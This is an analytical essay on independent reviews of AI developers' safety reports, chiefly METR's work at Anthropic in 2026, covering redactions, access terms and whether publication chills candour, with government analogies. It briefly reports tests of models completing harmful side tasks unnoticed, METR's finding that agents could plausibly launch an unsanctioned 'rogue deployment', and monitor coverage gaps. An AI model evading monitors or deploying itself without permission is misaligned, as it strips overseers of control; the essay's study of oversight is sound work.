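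The redactions had not increased as the disagreements did. Anthropic removed five passages and marked each with a footnote, labelling four removals as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR broadly accepted the labels, but pointed out that one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. It would have labelled the safety redaction as protecting operational security too. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. None of the five passages had much influence on METR's conclusions.

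Anthropic's private answers seem to have had more. It replied to more than two dozen questions, and METR noted in the review where a reply had changed its mind:

- Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR first rated the lack of detail about this as a significant issue, then reduced it to a minor one after hearing more. It also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, which staff had then checked in a basic way by hand.
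- Anthropic had published a worrying result from SHADE-Arena, the test in which a model tries to finish a harmful side task unnoticed. It told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. METR worried slightly less about that result, and slightly more that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.
- Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to count in its favour. After learning privately how much the scale and training had changed, and running its own tests, METR thought the difference might be too large for that.

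Elsewhere, METR withdrew an entire objection about why the model had become more willing to help with safety research, and left a note that private correspondence had resolved it. Readers can see that METR raised and dropped the objection, but not the explanation that satisfied METR.

The SHADE-Arena example is the most useful to the public because Anthropic's report gave a figure that the company thought was probably wrong. The correction happened to be reassuring. A worrying one would have mattered more to readers, and it would also have reached them through a reviewer who was free to repeat a private remark. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave each of these answers out of its report.

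METR published two versions of the review, one of the report it received on 11 February and one of a revision dated 3 March. It recommended the first version, as it did again with its May review, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. Until Anthropic did so, the second version discussed a document that the public had not seen.

### May 2026: no redactions and an unsupported conclusion

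The third case is the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, largely because of the staff survey. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redaction in the section.

This document had the fewest redactions of the three. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the section relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including Anthropic's internal tests of research ability, its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey. The report gave only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of the underlying material through other work with the company, and again did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it.

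A redaction statement therefore covers less than it appears to, because it includes only material that a developer wrote in its safety plan and then removed, not evidence that was never in the plan. A reviewer can close this gap by listing the non-public evidence it used, as METR did here in a few lines.

### What Anthropic promised in the autumn

In September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for slower AI development. In a passage quoted by Gyges, he wanted every leading developer to let in embedded teams of reviewers, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and their training. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and said Anthropic was committing to it without waiting for others. CNBC summarized his position on publishing the reviewers' findings as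 limited redactions.

Anthropic set out the limits more precisely on 15 October. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the company gave up any right to veto METR's publications. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, communications with lawyers, or details of how its models are built. METR can publicly describe the removals and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

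Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams had, and encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

The examples don't show how narrow the categories are, because they leave open whether one category covers information about computing power and training, which Anthropic counts as commercially sensitive. Customer data and legal advice rarely matter to a judgment about loss of control, so a reviewer loses little without them. But computing power and training matter a great deal to the question of how fast AI is improving itself. If they form one of the categories, Anthropic could technically keep its promise and still remove most of what a reader would want from a review of that subject.

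### The November assessment

METR published such a review on 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic also let them see forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR called this access unprecedented.

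Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The most important published evidence is a trend in the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny gives the figures:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period | Range |
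|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI trend, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same trend under other choices of method | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI trend, all developers' models | 1.4 times | |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to do well on tests than other companies' models, so the comparison hides part of a real gain. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but it was very unsure and thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025.

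The published evidence is substantial, and some of it weakens the main finding, but it is not the evidence that persuaded METR. METR disclosed at the top of its report that Anthropic had removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. In its May report on four companies, by contrast, METR wrote that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

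Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fairly good reason here, because if the danger is that AI research is speeding up too much, a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could make the danger worse. The same account would also help competitors take Anthropic's customers. Safety and commercial motives lead to the same cuts, so a reader cannot tell from them which motive prevailed.

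METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR wrote that the table and notes in the text together cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. In such cases, a reviewer has to either describe the redaction vaguely or negotiate for longer.

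The removed material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop research from accelerating further, such as a shortage of computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists the absence of observed bottlenecks as one of METR's two central conclusions and says Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all.

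Mowshowitz also thought METR was implying that it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. This may be right, but METR's wording does not establish it, and readers can easily assume that withheld material supports what they already believe. Evidence can be highly informative without pointing firmly in one direction, and METR wrote that much of what it saw was open to several interpretations.

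### Which agreement covered the assessment

METR stated in November that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the narrow categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. A third set of terms applied at the same time to a review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which covered another part of the August risk report and which METR published on 20 October.

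| | Review of 20 October | Anthropic's announcement of 15 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to veto | Yes | No | METR mentions none |
| What Anthropic could remove | Any part of the review | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Any non-public information |
| What it did remove | Nothing | | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The dates suggest that an older agreement covered the November assessment, which METR began nine weeks before the announcement and finished two weeks after it. Jurkovic and colleagues were in a similar position. They explained that METR had engaged them before the announcement, that they did not have the access the announcement described, and that they expected different terms in future. So the announcement did not automatically replace the terms of work already under way.

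But the November terms also differed from the old ones. Anthropic could have blocked the October review entirely, and the October reviewers worked only from the internal risk report, whereas the November team had deep access for eleven weeks. METR and Anthropic most likely made a separate agreement for the assessment in the summer and kept to it. METR's redaction summary does not name such an agreement, so this is an inference from the dates and the wording.

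If the inference is wrong, the promise of 15 October is much weaker than it seemed, because the "narrow categories" would in practice have come to cover any non-public information within three weeks of Anthropic announcing them. The first assessment that METR both begins and finishes after 15 October will settle the question, provided that METR says which terms applied and which category each redaction fell into.

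Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, over which it had the most contractual power, but removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment, over which it had less. The difference is probably due to what METR knew. A short review of a risk report contains little that would help a competitor, but a team that has studied the company's training data and forecasts for eleven weeks can hardly write a full report without including such material. Better access for reviewers may therefore lead to longer redactions, and a lightly redacted report is not a sign that the reviewer saw everything.

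### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR published its review of what the August risk report said about automated research alongside the assessment. When that report came out, the press repeated its public claim of less than a twofold speed-up, as in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The less certain version of the claim remained private for twelve weeks.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's rules refer to it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the test in the policy that took effect in July. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution plausibly explains the increase. In the August report, Anthropic listed an updated threshold for automated research among the recent changes to its rules. So a reader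 in August learned that the company was below a threshold, but not that the company thought it might have crossed it.

The public sentence was accurate if the central estimate was below two, but it dropped the uncertainty, as the white paper on Iraq did. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The franker wording probably would not have helped a competitor, since it reveals nothing about methods and barely changes the number.

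Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish the comparison and the judgment that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It had the right to strike any non-public information from METR's review, including the contents of its private report. This decision is the best evidence so far that Anthropic used its redactions to keep information from competitors and not to avoid embarrassment. But it is a single case, and outsiders cannot know whether the company removed other embarrassing passages along with the sensitive ones.

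The official wording had changed by November. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though she thinks the company already has.

### What a reader can check when the evidence is missing

The November assessment includes index scores as well as a verdict. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. METR's report also includes scores for internal models, and with those added the argument fails. The estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. Outsiders can examine the trend and dispute METR's choice of start date or comparison group, but they have to trust Anthropic's measurements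 of the models they cannot use.

They can also compare the verdict with other statements. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5. That estimate agrees with METR's, but it comes from the same company and probably draws on some of the same data, so it adds less support than a second source normally would.

The missing analysis of bottlenecks is a more serious problem, because it was supposed to address whether the acceleration will continue, and the alarming forecasts depend on that. Cotra and Mowshowitz both note that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence or full self-improvement within about a year. Readers know that METR saw nothing that would clearly stop the acceleration, but not where METR looked or how hard it would have been to see a bottleneck that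 was there.

Cotra works for METR but took no part in this project and had not seen the unredacted report, so she read the public version much as an outside scientist would. She concluded that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The team that had seen the evidence called this only "plausible", though it was judging the July models rather than the position in November. In September, Cotra had written that scientists should have to trust reviewers not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. On the question of bottlenecks, the November report gives readers little besides the reviewers' judgment.

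Without the evidence, readers have to rely largely on METR's reputation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Mowshowitz writes that the report led many people to expect faster progress. They may well have been right to change their minds, but a mistaken verdict from METR would have persuaded them just as much, and nobody outside could have found the mistake without the evidence.

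Better access does not solve this by itself. When Anthropic announced its October terms, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that reviewers' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter along with access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Readers cannot repeat an analysis whose inputs have been blacked out, but a second reviewer with the same access could, and could say whether they reached the same conclusion without publishing any sensitive material. That seems worth the expense for a question this important.

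Mowshowitz would rather send the evidence to Congress. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic, and wants members to see the full assessment and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena would at least give the redacted pages to people who do not depend on Anthropic's goodwill. Members would still have to read them, and few read the full intelligence estimate on Iraq when it was available to all of Congress in October 2002.

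## Whether the prospect of publication reduces access and candour

Anthropic let METR's staff study the company from the inside for eleven weeks in 2026, then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It dealt with the prospect of publication by cutting the report, not by keeping the reviewers out. People who favour confidentiality expect worse than that in general. Their prediction has three parts, which need separate tests:

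- **Access:** developers refuse reviews, or allow only narrow ones, if the reviewer may publish.
- **Staff candour:** employees tell reviewers less.
- **Reviewer candour:** reviewers soften what they write.

The prospect of publication might make a company's engineers guarded even if the company still admitted reviewers freely. The ideal test would compare reviews that differ only in who will read the findings, but there have been too few AI reviews, on terms too varied, to do this. The evidence is therefore indirect, and some of the best comes from governments.

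### What METR offered four companies

METR's industry-wide report of May 2026 is the most useful AI case because METR described what it conceded to get companies to take part. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR use the strongest models they had in-house and read those models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

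METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. No company could edit or block the public text, but METR made minor corrections and additions after the companies commented on the draft.

Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave for any reason without the public finding out. At least four companies therefore started, but a fifth could have read its private report and left without this appearing in the published account.

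The companies that stayed did so despite a fairly unwelcome conclusion. METR found that AI agents inside them plausibly could have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, although not a very robust one. METR also said that it had received more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluators had. We would not expect both to increase if there were a simple trade-off between them. But METR had offered the silent exit and generous redaction rights in return, so it is unclear how many of the four companies would have taken part without them.

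### Access after criticism

Anthropic's treatment of METR is the strongest evidence that publishing criticism does not reduce access. In May 2026 METR published its judgment that Anthropic had not supported its conclusion about automated research. By August a METR team was working inside the company, and in October Anthropic announced continuing, employee-like access.

OpenAI moved in the same direction. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at its offices investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to Charnock and colleagues, the reviewers could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. METR published its findings in August. The following month OpenAI's chief executive promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and in November the company gave one reviewer editorial control, whereas its 2025 contracts had required written approval.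 The heads of xAI and Microsoft have also signalled general support for embedded reviews.

This is weak evidence about the effect of publication, because the companies had other reasons to open up. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Its chief executive was publicly arguing for a slower industry, and embedded reviewers were central to his plan. The company was also weeks away from selling shares to the public. Such a company might have widened access whatever METR had written in May, and one with weaker safeguards or a less sympathetic chief executive might have narrowed it.

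Selection bias is a bigger problem, because a developer that lets reviewers in usually announces it, while one that turns them down has no reason to. Reviewers keep quiet too. Under the policy that METR (2026) describes, only the researchers directly involved know which developer has shared an unreleased model. That protects the developer's plans, but a failed negotiation may also leave no public record.

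Charnock and colleagues add that a voluntary system exposes participating companies to legal and reputational risk while shielding those that refuse. They think this could reduce how many developers take part or how much access they give. If they are right, published reviews disproportionately cover companies with less to hide or more to gain from looking open, so the public record makes the chilling effect look smaller than it is.

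A repeat of the four-company exercise, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026, would be more informative than another announcement or statement of principle. If the same companies return after seeing what METR published the first time, and without the option to withdraw silently, that would suggest publication does not deter them. If one does not return, publicity may have deterred it, or it may have had no staff to spare.

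### The cable from Kabul

There is little evidence on how employees of AI companies respond to the prospect of publication. Charnock and colleagues think that staff may say more to reviewers who work alongside them than they would through formal channels, including worries they have not raised with management. In their paper on internal deployments, they also cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Neither point settles what an engineer would say to a reviewer who is about to publish.

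The US State Department has argued about a similar question for decades. Since 1971, employees have been able to use its Dissent Channel to send senior officials messages disagreeing with policy. On 13 July 2021, 23 officials at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn about the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, and the city fell on 15 August.

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted the dissent cable, as his Democratic predecessor had. At a hearing in March 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken offered a briefing on its contents but not the document. He said that he read and answered every such cable and would not risk "a chilling effect on the willingness of others to come forward", according to the transcript in the committee's *McCaul Questions Blinken on Continued Failure to Produce Dissent Cable, Threatens Subpoena* (2023). Government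 Executive's *State, Union Say Complying With House Subpoena Would Create Chilling Effect* (2023) reports that Eric Rubin, the president of the diplomats' union, agreed and warned that fear of disclosure or retaliation might dissuade staff from giving their best advice.

The department's precedent was Henry Kissinger's refusal in the 1970s to give Congress a dissent on Cyprus. Thomas Boyatt, the retired ambassador who wrote it, told the committee that the chilling-effect argument was "bullshit". He believed Kissinger had withheld the message because it was so damaging. Two other former ambassadors, Ryan Crocker and James Jeffrey, also said that letting Congress read such cables would not deter dissent, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Reads Afghanistan Dissent Channel Cable and State Response* (2023). All three had left the service, so they no longer had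 careers to protect. Blinken had an interest in keeping an embarrassing cable hidden.

McCaul issued a subpoena and threatened to hold Blinken in contempt of Congress. In May the department let McCaul and the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee read the cable with the signatories' names removed. In a letter the committee released, McCaul accepted that the names should stay hidden but complained that only two of its 51 members could see the text. On 5 June the department agreed to let all of them read it, and he dropped the threat. According to the committee, Congress had never obtained a dissent cable before. Courthouse News Service's *Deal on Afghanistan withdrawal docs brings House GOP to drop Blinken subpoena* reported that it was not immediately clear whether members would see a redacted copy.

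The cable's contents did not stay private. Amu TV, an Afghan news outlet, reported that Representative Darrell Issa told the press that every prediction in the cable had come true and that it was "classified because it's embarrassing". The arrangement protected the authors' identities better than the cable's contents, and a worried diplomat would probably care more about staying anonymous. A reviewer of an AI safety plan could likewise publish what engineers said without naming them, although in a small team a colleague may guess who said it.

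### Whether the dissents stopped

If disclosure deters dissent, diplomats should have sent fewer dissent messages after June 2023. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the messages are sensitive and classified, which makes even their number hard to track (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Older figures are inconsistent. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) gives an average of almost nine a year and a record of 33 in 1977, but the journalist Kai Bird, writing for the Alicia Patterson Foundation in the early 1980s, counted 28 for that year.

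Bird's figures do show a steep fall, to five in a single year under President Reagan. Many officers told him they feared using the channel. But the cables were still secret, so disclosure is unlikely to explain the fall. Bird reported that the Carter administration had encouraged dissent, or at least had not stigmatised it, and officers under Reagan evidently expected a worse reception. Keeping a cable from Congress does not reassure a diplomat who fears the officials receiving it.

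Leaks offer another rough test of whether publicity deters dissent. In June 2016 *The New York Times* published a dissent in which 51 diplomats criticised American policy on Syria. Seven months later about a thousand State Department employees signed one against President Trump's travel ban, although a draft had already reached the press. Publicity did not deter everyone, but signing in such a large group offers protection that a lone dissenter lacks, and some signatories may have wanted the public to read it. According to the union's column in *The Foreign Service Journal*, leaks had also damaged trust between the administration and its diplomats. A secretary of state who expects dissents to appear in the newspaper may start treating them as political attacks.

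Better evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve. In 1993 many members of its interest-rate committee learned that staff had been keeping transcripts of their meetings, and the committee then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in a 2008 study that members afterwards became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. In 2018 Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used computer analysis of the transcripts to compare newer members with experienced ones. Newer members seemed to prepare more thoroughly once they knew about the transcripts, but they also became more inclined to conform when the committee discussed what to do.

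The prospect of publication did reduce candour somewhat at the Fed, even with a five-year delay. However, the Fed's transcripts attribute every remark to a named person, while a review of a safety plan normally summarises what staff said, so the effect on AI engineers is probably weaker unless reviewers quote them by name. Fed officials also prepared better, and engineers may likewise take more care over answers they know an outsider will check and publish.

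### What reviewers leave out

METR has acknowledged that its dependence on strong working relationships with companies affected its 2026 exercise in several ways. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

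The omitted claims are less troubling than they sound, since a careful editor would cut weak and marginal points about anyone. But METR did not say whether it would have cut an equally weak claim that flattered a company, and that is the important question. The missing comparisons are a greater loss to readers, because a legislator or a customer would want to know which company guards its agents least well. Companies also removed some interesting supporting details, and the text does not mark these removals because METR judged that its conclusions did not depend on the details. METR stands by those conclusions and wants clearer standards for future assessments.

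METR blamed its need for good relations with the companies, and confidentiality would not remove that need. A private report still goes to the people whose goodwill the reviewer needs. They may tolerate harsher criticism in private, but they can still decline to invite the reviewer back.

### The 2007 guidance and the Iran estimate

American intelligence officials were worried enough about softened judgments to issue guidance against routine publication. Congress had recently required publication of the key judgments from an intelligence estimate on Iraq, and by October 2007 the government had released judgments from three estimates that year. Dawn reported that David Shedd, a deputy to the director of national intelligence, told a congressional briefing that public release "affects the quality of what's written".

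On 24 October the director, Mike McConnell, wrote that key judgments should stay classified. Aftergood's *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates* (2007) reports his concern that analysts who expected publication would "adopt less bold approaches". McConnell would consider exceptions only after the agencies' chiefs had approved the whole estimate, so that the drafters could not plan for one. This largely continued past practice. Government Executive's *Keeping Secrets* (2008) reports that, by his own count, the government had released only a handful of key judgments from hundreds of estimates.

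Two experts disagreed about whether the prospect of publication makes intelligence estimates less candid, though neither cited an estimate that had changed because of it. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who advised the CIA on declassification, said that an author would find it hard not to wonder how a sentence would read in *The New York Times*. Michael Tanji, a veteran intelligence employee who had worked on several estimates, replied that public opinion was not a consideration.

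The government published part of the Iran estimate within six weeks, although its authors had expected it to stay secret. According to *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013), the agencies' chiefs approved the 140-page estimate on 27 November and explicitly decided not to release any of it. President George W. Bush ordered the release of the key judgments that weekend.

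The official reason for publishing, given in *Statement by the Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence* (Kerr, 2007), was that the agencies had often cited their 2005 assessment in public and now had to correct it. Vice President Dick Cheney said more bluntly that the text would have leaked anyway.

The agencies had been bold in contradicting their own earlier judgment and the president's public statements. But they had written for officials who already knew that Iran was still enriching uranium, so the opening sentence, on the 2003 halt, misled other readers. The 2002 white paper on Iraq was still a fresh memory, and McConnell felt "trapped", he said in Iran Watch's *Media Roundtable with National Intelligence Director Mike McConnell (Excerpts)* (2009), because any change to the text would have looked like manipulation.

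McConnell also described the version he would have written for the public. It would have begun by explaining that a nuclear weapons programme needs fissile material, a warhead and a delivery system, and that Iran had stopped work only on the design of the warhead. That version is clearer than the real one and almost as bold. It does not fit well with his warning of October 2007, because the prospect of publication would have improved the opening.

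Bush's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, likewise said that a public document would have read "very differently". His evidence is weaker because the finding had hurt the policy he was defending, so he might have wanted a softer text for other reasons. Treverton advised writing key judgments as if they would become public, and adding context without "pulling punches".

Thomas Fingar, who had overseen the estimate, wrote in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* that critics tried to discredit it after its release by attacking individuals. Five days after the release, the agencies' leaders were already defending their analysts' integrity in *Iran NIE Example of Solid Analytic Tradecraft* (Kerr, 2007). Fingar accepted Bush's argument for correcting the record, but he thought the episode strengthened the case for delaying most releases and hiding the authors' names.

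The agencies stood by their main finding, and senior officials were still repeating it in early 2012. By then, a retreat would also have been public and embarrassing. Only someone with access to the later, secret estimates could tell whether the attacks made the agencies more timid in them.

### Records that a court can demand

A developer's lawyers may object to a review even when nobody plans to publish it. Charnock and colleagues point out that reviewers who learn of a possible breach of law may have to report it, and that a court may order the disclosure of their records. Their example is Capital One, an American bank that suffered a large data breach in 2019. The security firm Mandiant wrote a report on the breach for the bank's lawyers. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand the report over. The bank argued that the report was protected because Mandiant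 had prepared it for the lawsuit, but the court found the bank would have commissioned much the same report anyway. The bank had also shared the report with dozens of employees and several regulators.

Capital One had not published the report, but that did not protect it from a court order. A nondisclosure agreement binds only the people who sign it and does not override such an order. A reviewer's notes would also still exist if the reviewer left without commenting publicly. Legal exposure is therefore mainly a reason to fear the review itself, and a developer that refuses access on these grounds might also refuse a confidential review.

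Publication adds somewhat to the risk, because it tells potential claimants that a record exists and gives them part of it without a lawsuit. The suggested remedies are modest. A contract can require the reviewer to tell the developer about any demand for records, unless the law forbids it, and to ask the court to limit who may read them. Employees deserve a warning too, because a subpoena could force a reviewer to disclose an interview they had promised to keep confidential.

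### Data that would settle the question

Each part of the claim needs its own evidence, most of which developers and reviewers could collect without publishing anything sensitive.

| Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Do developers refuse or narrow access? | A register of reviews that reviewers proposed and developers accepted, refused or abandoned, with the publication terms on offer |
| Do employees say less? | Interviews in which reviewers ask the same questions but vary, at random, whether the answers may appear in a public report |
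| Do reviewers soften their text? | A comparison of private and public reports by someone who depends on neither the reviewer nor the developer |

METR and the four companies already hold the documents for the last of these. The interviews would be harder because reviewers would have to keep a promise of secrecy even if an engineer revealed something alarming. Reviewers could agree in advance on a few exceptions, such as an imminent danger to life, and explain them to everyone they interview.

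The register would matter most, because it would show refusals. Each entry should record the access the reviewer requested and the access the developer granted, since a developer can narrow a review without refusing it. It should also record the developer's reason for any refusal or limit. Some reasons will be excuses, so the pattern across different publication terms would be better evidence than any single explanation. If developers accepted confidential reviews much more often than otherwise similar public ones, it would be hard to deny that the prospect of publication reduces access.

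Developers may dislike even a private record of their refusals, so a neutral body would probably have to hold the names and release only totals. Totals can still reveal a company's identity because so few developers build the most capable models. If METR announced that five companies had begun its 2026 exercise, readers could start guessing the fifth from a short list. Pooling several reviewers' figures over a year or more would hide individual companies better, but the results would take longer to appear.

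## What may be removed from a report, and who decides

A developer that gives reviewers access will want to remove some of what they write. Most people would let it remove information that could help someone cause harm, but not facts just because they embarrass the company. Trade secrets are harder to judge, especially when the developer says they would be dangerous if a rival had them.

### Dangerous, valuable and embarrassing information

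The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) is the standard account of dangerous information. The hazard may lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or in a general idea from which a capable person could work out the rest. Bostrom also described attention hazards, in which the facts are already public but singling them out tells a bad actor where to look.

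The clearest example of what may be removed from a safety review is a list of the company's systems that its monitors do not yet cover. The list would help anyone who wanted to avoid the monitors, including a misbehaving model that could read it. A developer that removes such a passage should be able to say who could misuse it, how, and what fix would make it safe to publish.

In American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. One example is the amount of computing power used to train an unannounced model. Publishing the figure would mainly hurt the company's owners, but a reviewer may need it to explain why the model is likely to be much more capable than the last one. Courts have also protected knowledge of what does not work, since a rival could save money by not repeating the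 failed work. A developer could therefore claim that a failed safety technique is a trade secret, even though the public would want to know that it failed.

A finding might embarrass a company by showing that staff skipped a test its own rules required. Charnock and colleagues expect pressure to leave out near misses, even those that exposed an important weakness, on the grounds that nobody was hurt.

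Bostrom's list of information hazards includes damage to a firm that loses its intellectual property, and even embarrassment. The term covers bad reasons for redaction as well as good ones, so it cannot justify a redaction by itself. Bostrom also thought that the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing, since the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms.

One passage can contain all three kinds of material. For example, an account of a skipped test might name an unreleased model and describe the safeguard that the test was meant to check. The developer can remove the name and the description but still report that staff skipped the test. To find out whether the developer is removing a detail to avoid embarrassment, a reviewer can ask whether it has published the same kind of detail when the result was good.

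### When a secret would speed up rivals

Anthropic gave a reason of this mixed kind for its cuts to METR's November assessment, saying that the information could accelerate other developers. The argument is that the passage contains something rivals do not know, that they would use it to progress faster, and that this faster progress would add more danger than the public's better understanding would remove.

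The argument for removing these passages is serious, because a company cannot take back a published method, and the least careful developer can use it as easily as the most careful. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so one good idea could matter a great deal to one of them. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly could want these passages removed without caring about the company's profits.

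But a report can speed up rivals by showing them a method or by frightening them into moving faster, and these risks call for different cuts. Charnock and colleagues' warning about news of a shift in computing power concerns the second risk. Removing the evidence does little to prevent that fright once the headline is out, as METR's was. The argument about rivals can therefore justify removing an account of how Anthropic sped up its research, but it hardly justifies removing a figure for the size of the speedup alone.

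Developers have also chosen to publish alarming numbers. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported an average fourfold gain in productivity among staff who used its Mythos Preview model. That figure gave rivals as much reason to hurry as most of what a reviewer could add.

The argument is also very broad. Almost any trade secret of an AI developer would help its rivals go faster, so a company that accepts the argument without limits can remove every commercial secret in the name of safety. The company gains from the cut whether or not the public does, which is a reason to test the claim and not to take it on trust. Several limits would help:

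- **A stated mechanism.** The developer says whether it fears that rivals will copy a method or that they will react to the news.
- **A substitute.** It replaces an exact figure with a range or a ratio. Charnock and colleagues suggest such normalised figures for computing power.
- **An expiry date.** Rivals may discover the same method within a few model releases, and after that the secret protects nobody.
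- **Consistency.** It cannot remove from a review what it tells investors, customers or job candidates.
- **An outside reader.** Someone who does not gain from the secret reads the whole passage and checks the claim.

American law on chemicals shows why the outside reader matters. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to keep information about a chemical secret. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that about 95 per cent of notices about new chemicals included information that the company claimed was confidential. The EPA challenged about 14 submissions a year, and the companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged. The agency presumably picked the weakest claims, but companies had still made them and dropped them when challenged.

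Congress tightened the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The EPA must now review at least a quarter of most kinds of confidentiality claim, and a claim lapses after ten years unless the company justifies renewing it. Companies cannot keep health and safety studies confidential, although they can still withhold how they make a chemical. A similar rule for AI would have protected an account of how Anthropic speeds up its research, but probably not METR's reasons for thinking that nothing would soon slow that research down. Some passages would contain both, and someone would still have to separate the two.

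### The American rule against hiding mistakes

The US government faced the same problem with military and diplomatic secrets, and wrote a rule against the bad reasons. Section 1.7 of Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information, or to keep it classified, for any of four purposes:

- to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error;
- to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency";
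- to restrain competition;
- to prevent or delay the release of information that does not need protection for national security.

Under the ban on restraining competition, an American official may not use secrecy to protect a company's lead over its rivals, but AI developers redact trade secrets for that very purpose. This is another reason for a developer to label its commercial redactions as commercial and use the word "safety" only for the others.

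The order also tells officials not to classify something if they have significant doubt that it needs protection. Employees with access to a document who think it is wrongly classified are "encouraged and expected" to challenge the classification, and agencies may not punish them for doing so. An official who knowingly or negligently breaks the rules can face penalties, including dismissal.

In practice the penalties have had little effect. J. William Leonard, who supervised classification across the government as head of the Information Security Oversight Office from 2002 to 2007, has said he knew of no official who had been punished for classifying too much. In 2011 he filed a formal complaint about a National Security Agency document that prosecutors had used against a former employee, Thomas Drake, because he thought it contained no secrets. His successor rejected the complaint in 2012.

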